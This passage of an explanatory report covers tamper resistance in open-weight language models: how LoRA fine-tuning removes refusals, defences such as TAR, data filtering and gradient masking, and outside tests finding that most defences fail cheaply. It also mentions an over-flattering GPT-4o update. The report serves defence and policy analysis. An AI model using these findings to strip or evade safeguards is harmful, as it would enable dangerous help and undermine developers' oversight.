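# Tamper-Resistant AI Models and the Users Who Need to Change Them

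## Model weights, fine-tuning and the three kinds of lock

A tamper-resistant AI model is one whose developer has tried to make its safety behaviour hard to remove. The idea applies mainly to models that anyone can download, because anyone with a copy can retrain it, and retraining can remove a refusal to help with, say, a biological weapon. But hospitals, companies and researchers also retrain general models to suit their own work, and a measure that obstructs someone planning a weapon can obstruct these users too. Developers and governments therefore have to decide who should be able to get past such measures, and who should authorise it.

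### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a fixed sequence of calculations plus a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To write text, a computer converts the words so far into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. The computer sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the model's guesses with real text and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The model's knowledge of pharmacology and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests are stored in the same weights, with no labels to distinguish them. A model can have billions of weights. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested downloadable models with 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters.

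Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, using far less than the original training did. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, advises customers to try careful prompting first and to consider fine-tuning once they have 100 or more labelled examples, each pairing an input with the output they want. Fine-tuning shifts the weights so that the model's answers look more like the examples. The change stays in the model, unlike a prompt instruction, which has to be included every time.

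Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The common cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on beside them. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, W₀, has m rows and n columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r (the rank) is a small number such as 8 or 16. Full fine-tuning adjusts all m × n numbers in a table, while LoRA adjusts only mr + rn (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

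Training a small add-on instead of the whole model sometimes gives worse results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews comparisons of the two methods. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues matched or beat full fine-tuning while training 10,000 times fewer parameters. On the much smaller Llama 2, add-ons of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning, and rank 256 matched it for learning to follow instructions but not for absorbing large amounts of new text. A small add-on is probably enough for a user who wants a house style, but teaching a model a new body of knowledge may require more.

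People who want to remove a model's safeguards, meaning anything that keeps it from giving dangerous help, can use the same cheap retraining. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith used LoRA and a set of harmful examples to retrain several downloadable models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Retraining cut the refusal rate on the test's unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

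### Downloadable models and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a partner controls, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this difference affects safety. The company behind a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot recall copies of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, and anyone who has a copy can delete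 any filter that came with it.

Open-weight models have benefits as well as risks. In a July 2026 post, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also warned that guardrails are very hard to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw them after release. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that professionals run such models on their own machines because some data must stay on the premises and a regulator or court may want an audit trail. Open-weight models can also be powerful. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as approaching the performance of the leading American systems.

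In a halfway arrangement, which also exists, a customer uploads training data, the company fine-tunes the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. The company decides which models it offers on these terms and for how long.

### Three kinds of lock

*Technical locks* are built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse, keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it, or train the model so that later retraining is slow and expensive. Tamper resistance measures how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the model. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at most make removing them difficult.

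*Service locks* are restrictions around a model that a company runs itself. They include filters on inputs and outputs, and the lack of a fine-tuning option. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. The notice gives no reason, but customers who need to retrain a model cannot do so whether the motive was safety or business. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model that Amazon's cloud customers can fine-tune, a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku. Google Cloud still offers several kinds of tuning for its Gemini models.

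A refusal can belong to either category, depending on how the user accesses the model. In a downloaded copy, it is a pattern in the weights that the user can try to train away. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so the refusal comes as part of the service.

*Legal locks* are rules about what people may do. Most are contracts. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, business customers may not reverse engineer the service or bypass its safety mitigations. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five providers and found that such terms vary considerably and create particular complications for security researchers. Open-weight models often carry licences too. Another legal lock is anti-circumvention law, the part of copyright law that forbids people to break digital locks on protected works, though how far it applies to a model's safeguards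 is unsettled. Legal locks do not physically stop anyone, but they deter people who want to avoid a lawsuit, including most hospitals but few terrorists.

### One clinic, five acts

A clinic might want a model to draft referral letters in its own format from its own patient records. It could start with MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model. Google says the model is not yet clinical-grade and will likely need further fine-tuning, which users may do with their own data on whatever machines they like. The licence, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement and its restrictions on use, mark the changed files, and seek authorisation from a health regulator where the law calls for it.

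The table shows which lock would block the clinic. It omits privacy law, which governs the records and has little to do with the model.

| What the clinic does | Technical lock | Service lock | Legal lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a downloaded model on its records | Gets in the way only if it also hampers harmless training | None, since the clinic runs its own copy | Licence allows it, with conditions |
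| Fine-tunes a closed model on the same records | Comes into play only if the company offers fine-tuning | Stops the clinic outright if the company offers no fine-tuning | Company's terms apply |
| Deletes a filter that came with a downloaded model | None, since the filter is outside the weights | None | Licence may forbid it |
| Retrains a downloaded model to answer questions it refuses | The main obstacle, if the lock is any good | None | Licence or anti-circumvention law may forbid it |
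| Gives its modified model to another hospital | None | None | Licence conditions pass to the new holder |

The first row is the everyday case, and the clinic faces few obstacles to it today. The fourth row is different because the user needs to remove the model's refusals, which a technical lock is designed to prevent. Suppose the clinic has a poisons specialist who needs straight answers about lethal doses, and the model refuses every such question as a threat. Training the model on referral letters would not remove those refusals.

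### What a lock acts on

A lock responds to what someone does to the model, but whether the act is legitimate depends on who does it and why. If a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner run the same training program on the same data with the same settings, they end up with the same weights, and no lock inside the weights could have allowed one and stopped the other. The training calculation doesn't include the facts that distinguish the two users, such as an employer, a biosafety committee or a plan.

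The other locks can potentially take more account of who the user is and what they intend. A licence can restrict use by purpose. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), for example, forbids using the medical models to facilitate dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. OpenAI's clause on safety mitigations instead covers an act regardless of the reason for it. A company that runs its own model could also consider who is asking, since it holds customer accounts, but in practice it often doesn't. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial vendors regularly refuse help with authorised security testing, where the tester has a contract and written permission to attack the system. That is one firm's experience, but it shows that knowing who the customer is helps only if the company uses that information when deciding how to respond.

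Legitimate adaptation, meaning a change to a model for a lawful and beneficial purpose, covers two situations. Ordinary adaptation leaves the safeguards alone. The clinic with its referral letters, for example, doesn't need to change the model's refusals, and a well-made lock could in principle let it work undisturbed. How closely real locks achieve this is a technical question. Other adaptation requires lifting a safeguard, and better engineering alone can't make a lock compatible with that, because a lock that let anyone lift the safeguard would fail at its purpose. Someone has to decide that a particular user may lift it, and there has to be a way to give that user access.

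### Safeguards lost by accident

The two differ clearly in intention but less clearly in effect, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards that the user meant to keep. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models on general question-and-answer data that contained no safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and data five times from different random starting points, then tested the resulting models with 440 unsafe requests. Every combination complied substantially more often than the original model. The size of the increase varied partly by chance. One recipe produced a model that complied with 73% of the requests on one run and 82% on another. When the researchers instead trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, most of the increase disappeared. This points to unfamiliar content or format as the cause, and a clinic's records would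 be highly unfamiliar to a model.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes the closest match to the clinic. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with LoRA on harmless medical exam questions, it refused only 62% to 67% of harmful prompts on three standard tests. Asif and Amiri's explanation is that refusal depends on a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that training for an unrelated task pushes activity off those directions. They then added a penalty for any change along those directions, which kept refusals at about 95%. Accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5%, against 79.2% with plain LoRA.

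Results for finished medical models are more mixed. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 of them with the general models they came from, by giving them instructions that would make a hospital robot harm or neglect patients. Only seven of the medical versions complied less often than their general counterparts, and the average difference was no larger than chance would produce. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma did worse than its counterpart, while the 27-billion-parameter version did better. These findings contradict the laboratory results less than they may seem to, because the typical open-weight model in the study already violated medical ethics in about 73% of trials, so many of the general models had little safe behavior to lose. Companies that release medical models may also add safety training.

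A user can sometimes repair the damage afterwards. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical version of Llama 2. It still refused every plainly worded harmful request in their test, but it complied with 31% of attacks by a program that searches for phrasings to defeat refusals. They copied the original model's refusal direction into its weights, with no further training, and the figure fell to 4%. But the user has to know that the model needs repair, and a few blunt questions would not have revealed the problem here. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers don't know when their models need repair.

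The accidental loss of refusals complicates the case both for and against locks. Fraser and colleagues point out that a user can deliberately attack a closed model with harmless data, which passes the owner's screening for harmful examples. Inspecting the training data therefore does not reliably reveal the user's intent. But the clinic wants the refusals to survive its own training run, so it would benefit from a lock that preserved them, provided the model could still learn to write the letters.

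## What tamper resistance is and how much of it exists

If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues hold, "tamper-resistant" is a matter of degree. A developer who uses the term should say how much effort the safeguard withstands, and from whom. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest following the example of ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

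### Measuring the attacker's effort

Removing a safeguard by retraining takes suitable data, computing power and the skill to run the training. Tamper resistance is how much more of these resources an attacker needs because of the safeguard, so a useful claim states how much of each the attacker has. Most researchers report only computing effort, counted in steps or tokens. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples, and a token is a word or part of a word. Step counts from different experiments are hard to compare, partly because some researchers use 16 examples per step and others use 64.

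*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) defines tamper resistance more formally. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on a safety test after its weights undergo a broad range of strong attacks, each with a limited computing budget. The released model must also be useful, because otherwise a developer could meet the definition by overwriting the weights with random noise. The definition leaves out attackers who can afford a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

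Resistance to trick prompts, or jailbreaks, is separate from tamper resistance, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A trick prompt gets a dangerous answer out of a model without changing the weights, so it can work on a closed model too. Tamirisa and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with a defence that had resisted trick prompts. After tampering, trick prompts succeeded against it 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version after the same tampering. Conversely, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, including some with safeguards meant to survive retraining, and found that methods that needed fewer resources and no retraining still produced many more harmful answers.

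### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed. It simulates tampering while the developer is still training the model, and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave it an initial safeguard that scrambled its internal activity on text about a dangerous subject. They made separate versions for biology, chemistry and hacking. Then they repeated this cycle 750 times:

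1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much the attacked copy has learned about the dangerous subject.
3. Calculate how to shift the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Calculate how to shift the original weights to preserve performance on harmless text.
5. Apply both shifts to the original and discard the copy.

The training looks for the weights θ that minimise a sum of two parts:

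λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

In the first part, attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, D_TR is text on the dangerous subject, and E is an average over different attacks. The penalty L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks knowledge of the subject. In the second part, the penalty L_retain is low when the unattacked model predicts harmless text (D_retain) well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts. For biology and hacking, the researchers weighted resistance four times as heavily as retention.

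Doing step 3 exactly would take a great deal of computation, because the computer would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack. As a shortcut, the researchers treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculated the correction for the attacked copy and applied it to the original.

The choice of L_TR also mattered. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which are trained so that any attempt to adapt them to a harmful task fails. They used a small, older type of language model and rewarded it for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same reward, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They instead rewarded the attacked model for uncertainty, so that it would spread its guesses across many possible next words,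 and the defence eventually held for all 64 simulated steps.

The TAR evaluation used WMDP, a set of four-choice questions on specialist knowledge that serves as a stand-in for weapons expertise, where random guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with older defences averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions.

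The average makes TAR look stronger than it was. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the biology score at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, close to the undefended score. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the worst case is a better measure of risk than the average.

### Hundreds or thousands of steps?

The abstracts of the two versions of the TAR paper differ on how much tampering the method survives. In the earlier version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote of "thousands" of steps. They tested 28 attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps by default and for 5,000 in some cases. In the version published at a 2025 conference, they wrote of "hundreds" of steps and tested 26 attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The average biology score after an attack was 31.3% in the earlier experiments and 35.2% in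 the later ones.

Each figure matches the experiments in its own version of the paper, but it describes how long the researchers' attacks lasted and doesn't mean that every attack of that length failed. Even the 2024 version reports that TAR was not robust to two of the 28 attacks tested. A fair summary of the published evidence is that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in most of the attacks tried.

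Outside testers found these defences less effective. Qi and colleagues took the protected models that the developers of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, had released, and repeated the original attacks five times each with ordinary random variation. RepNoise had seemed to hold in a single run, but in two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR had the same weakness, and small changes to the tests made both defences look much less effective. Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to broad claims based on narrow tests.

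The gap between developers' and outsiders' results seems general. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defence withstands thousands of hostile training examples or more, but the best result outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. That estimate covers defences added after the main training.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a badly damaged model would be less useful to an attacker. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of the 21 had extra defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score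 by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only 0.18 on the general-knowledge test even before tampering, compared with about 0.45 without it.

The researchers also built seven published defences into three models, and none reliably withstood full-strength attacks. A recent self-destructing design changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. The defences did better when the researchers limited the attacker to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful. Under those limits, a defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for the purpose, cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength attack. A defence that is nearly useless against a determined user can therefore still be worth having against a careless or poorly equipped one.

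### Data filtering: never teaching the material

TAR and similar methods try to suppress knowledge a model already has, whereas data filtering keeps the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, examines the rest, removing documents on the dangerous subject and keeping ordinary biology that shares its vocabulary. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training did. For the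 most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after the initial training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those added defences, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The clinic, for example, could therefore retrain a filtered model on its referral letters without accidentally restoring knowledge of bioweapons.

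Filtering controls only what a model has stored, so the filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence closed this gap, but a stronger attack defeated every combination of defences the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, because these don't depend on a small body of precise facts. The tests used multiple-choice questions on fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about whether a tampered model could help with a real weapon.

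### What 10,000 steps cost

The 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in each model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end processors for a set of four attacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such attack takes close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as an amount the models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues, describing the same experiment, treat it as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost knowledge. On either reading, the price of computing would stop very few people.

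The training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection of documents. That collection, the WMDP questions and similar material for other subjects together cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker starting from nothing might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get substantial help from experts. Dangerous material could be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless stand-in used in research. But they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result. Maiwald and colleagues attach the same condition to their $100 estimate, and add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

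Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some already leave data on certain viruses out of the training set as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses but left their other abilities almost intact. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 processor-hours and cost $47 to $79. Getting the data was less of an obstacle here, since the proteins came from a standard scientific database.

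### New methods in 2026

Several groups have tried to improve on document filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took 13 times as much training after token filtering as after RMU, a leading method for making a finished model forget a subject. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

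In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with both needed 2.09 million, or 20 times as many.

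That is the largest recent improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 1/10,000 of the model's original training. When the attack continued beyond that point, the suppressed model still scored lower on medical questions than the ordinary filtered model, but it was no longer more resistant than one trained with token-level filtering. The result can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, because the models, subjects and tests differed.

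It is uncertain how these methods would perform on the largest models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the training needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold between the smallest and largest models tested, while the amount needed to undo filtering alone stayed roughly flat. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a proportion of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend for one of their tasks. All of these models were small compared with leading open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

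Researchers also disagree about why filtering works. The natural explanation is that a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges this with the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers rewrote the unfiltered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form. The model behaved exactly as before, but in their tests it took longer to retrain than the filtered model. The finding is limited to the attacks and budget they used, but it means that slow retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. A regulator therefore couldn't certify a model as tamper-resistant just by inspecting its training data, because someone would also have to test it with attacks.

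On present evidence, filtering is the most durable safeguard that researchers have tested on a language model of several billion parameters. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) puts the gain from carefully selecting training data at roughly tenfold. Suppression during training may add to that, but only if the result for 1-billion-parameter models carries over to much larger ones.

### What a policy-maker can assume

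Policy-makers can count on tamper resistance to make tampering somewhat slower and more expensive, but how much depends on the attacker. Accidental damage to safeguards, which can happen when users retrain a model for innocent reasons, is the easiest case. Filtering training data protects well against it, while trained refusals are often lost.

Novices who can't retrain a model face a real barrier, but it may not last, because once one skilled person alters the weights and shares them, anyone can download them. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. AI assistance could also make up for a lack of skill. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if a model can help an attacker with the engineering, tamper resistance becomes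 largely a question of money.

Tamper resistance would delay skilled attackers who already have suitable data by hours or days. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The filtering experiments suggest a cost of less than $100 for models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Larger models would cost more to retrain, but no published test shows how much more.

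Filtering probably does most to hinder attackers who have the skill but not the data. They might need tens of thousands of dollars and a specialist's help, which could be too much for an individual or a small group. This is the least certain estimate, since nobody has measured how long it would take to assemble the data for a real weapon. Filtering would not meaningfully hinder a government or large company that could train its own model.

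These delays are likely to shrink after release. The developer can't strengthen copies that people have already downloaded, while attackers can keep looking for better methods and use cheaper computing. A test result from the day of release is therefore roughly an upper limit on how well the model will resist tampering later.

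## Blocking harmful retraining while leaving useful retraining possible

Making retraining slow and expensive hinders attackers, but it could equally hinder the clinic with its referral letters. The clinic needs a defense that makes it hard to teach a model about weapons but leaves it easy to teach it about letters. Researchers have partly achieved this for harmless subjects that have little to do with weapons. In virology, however, honest users and attackers may want to teach the model the same things. The most promising idea there is to keep the knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can include or leave out.

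### Four conditions for a selective lock

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions that a protected model should meet.

*Resistance* means that harmful training fails. The developer chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and the highest acceptable level, φ. A protected model M* has strong resistance if it never exceeds that level, however many training steps t an attacker takes:

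f(M* after t steps) ≤ φ, for every t

Weak resistance means only that exceeding the level takes more training steps than the attacker can run. The defences that have held up at all in published tests offer weak resistance.

*Stability* means that the protected model, before anyone retrains it, does harmless tasks about as well as the unprotected one. *Generalization* means that the defence also works against harmful data the developer didn't have when building it, since the developer never sees the attacker's dataset. A defence built with examples of abusive text might block retraining on other abusive text but not on instructions for committing crimes. Rosati and colleagues leave open how far protection against one kind of harm can extend to another.

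*Trainability* means that the protected model can still learn harmless tasks. If g measures performance on a harmless task, the condition is:

g(M* after t₁ steps) ≈ g(M after t₂ steps), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here M is the unprotected model and ε is a small tolerance, so the protected model has to learn about as well and as fast as M. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that nobody can train would still stop attackers. But they expect that without it, many people would feel pressure to undo the defence to do harmless training. Any tools those people shared would help attackers too.

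A model can fail any one of these conditions except resistance while meeting the other three. If a developer made the weights barely respond to any training, the model would resist every harmful dataset and answer questions as well as before, but the clinic couldn't teach it anything. Another model might resist attacks and learn letters readily but fail on stability, because the protection had wiped out much of its general knowledge. A third might be capable, trainable and resistant to the developer's own harmful examples, yet fail to resist an attacker's different ones. A model without resistance also fails on generalization, because it has no protection to generalize. An ordinary open-weight model, for example, is stable and trainable but fails the other two conditions.

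### What protection has cost so far

Models protected with TAR, the method that simulates attacks during training, can still learn some new material. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the model with biology safeguards and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the one with chemistry safeguards. Scores on the hazardous questions changed by no more than two points. The researchers didn't report the same training on an unprotected model, so the test doesn't show whether TAR models learn as well as they would without the safeguards. Some of the gain may also have come from recovering general ability, which TAR had reduced by 12.6 percentage points in the biology model and 11.7 in the chemistry model.

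Another side effect of TAR is that when a model successfully resists an attack, it becomes bad at harmless subjects as well as the dangerous one. The developer has no reason to mind this when the user is an attacker, but Tamirisa and colleagues warn that it can also happen to a well-meaning user whose data includes some of the blocked subject. Such data can be easy to miss. The researchers found a significant amount of blocked content in a general dataset they had used as harmless material, and they had to clean it and train new models. A hospital with thousands of notes on infectious disease would find it harder to identify and remove such content.

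Some other defences reduce general ability even more. When Hossain and colleagues applied CTRL and T-Vaccine to Llama models, scores on a general-knowledge test fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. Attackers could still make the models harmful. When the researchers tuned the settings of two other defences against a weak attack, the loss of general ability shrank in five of six cases. For one Llama model with the Booster defence, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.08.

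The most recent method with published figures on harmless training is BECON, from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Fine-tuning is rather like walking downhill, with the model's error as the height, and BECON changes the shape of the hill for harmful examples. Earlier researchers had tried to do this by raising the condition number, κ, which is the hill's sharpest curvature divided by its gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped problem, the squared distance from the best weights after t steps is at most

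(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × the squared distance at the start

After 50 steps, less than 1% can remain with κ = 10, but up to 95% can remain with κ = 1,000. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a high κ allows slow training but doesn't guarantee it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also flatten the loss surface around the released weights, so that each harmful step achieves little. In one test, a model with standard safety training gave harmful replies 23.9% of the time after fine-tuning on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. Raising κ reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone reduced it to 10.4%, and the two together reduced it to 3.7%.

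BECON can be selective because it calculates these changes from harmful examples, and the slope for other data doesn't have to change as well. The table compares a Llama 2 model with and without the protection.

| Test | Unprotected | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| *Before further training* | | |
| General knowledge | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Easy science questions | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 59.0% | 55.3% |
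| Avoiding common falsehoods | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| *After harmless fine-tuning for the task* | | |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School maths problems | 18.2% | 16.0% |

The maths result is the main sign of lost trainability, but whether it counts as a loss depends on the comparison model. A Llama 2 model with only standard safety training reached 12.2% after fine-tuning on clean maths data, which is worse than the BECON model. Most developers would otherwise release a model with standard safety training, so BECON may not worsen their users' results on this task. However, its resistance to harmful retraining is weak. The protected model gave harmful replies 1% of the time after five passes through a purely harmful dataset, 27% after 20 passes and 52% after 100, which is close to the results for TAR and RepNoise.

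The evidence on trainability is thin and comes from easy cases. The tests covered film reviews, news, maths and economics, which have almost nothing in common with weapons, so they don't show whether a model protected against bioweapons training could still learn hospital microbiology. Rosati and colleagues also recommend testing on tasks that a model does badly before training, so that any failure to learn is obvious.

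### When both users need the same knowledge

A model can resist harmful retraining and still allow useful retraining only if the harmful and harmless data teach it different things. In virology, they often teach the same things. A vaccine team may need to know which mutations let a virus escape existing antibodies, and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous could use the same information. Better sorting of the training data wouldn't help, because the same research paper serves both purposes.

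When subjects overlap only partly, as most do, precise sorting helps, but it is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who wants to remove nearly all the dangerous material therefore also loses a good deal of ordinary biology.

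Immunization would block more useful retraining if developers applied it to whole professional fields. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work might extend it to high-risk areas that aren't harmful in themselves, including health, law and finance. Immunizing a model against medical training would deliberately prevent clinics from adapting it to their work.

### Keeping a subject in a removable part

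A developer that can't separate safe virology knowledge from dangerous may still be able to separate virology from everything else the model knows. It could put virology in a capability module, a part of the model that holds one body of knowledge and that the developer can switch on or delete. Everyone could then have the general model, and only some users would have the module.

Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. Articles clearly about biology changed only the reserved weights. For some articles clearly about other subjects, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. All other articles could change any weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to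 zero.

The SGTM model was compared with two models trained on filtered data. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other, more strictly filtered, also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on subjects close to biology, the SGTM model did worse on biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Both the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach an ordinary model's level in biology. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million.

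### How GRAM works

SGTM produced one removable subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, carried out the work with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. The method has five steps:

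1. Sort the training data into general text and a separate set for each dual-use subject.
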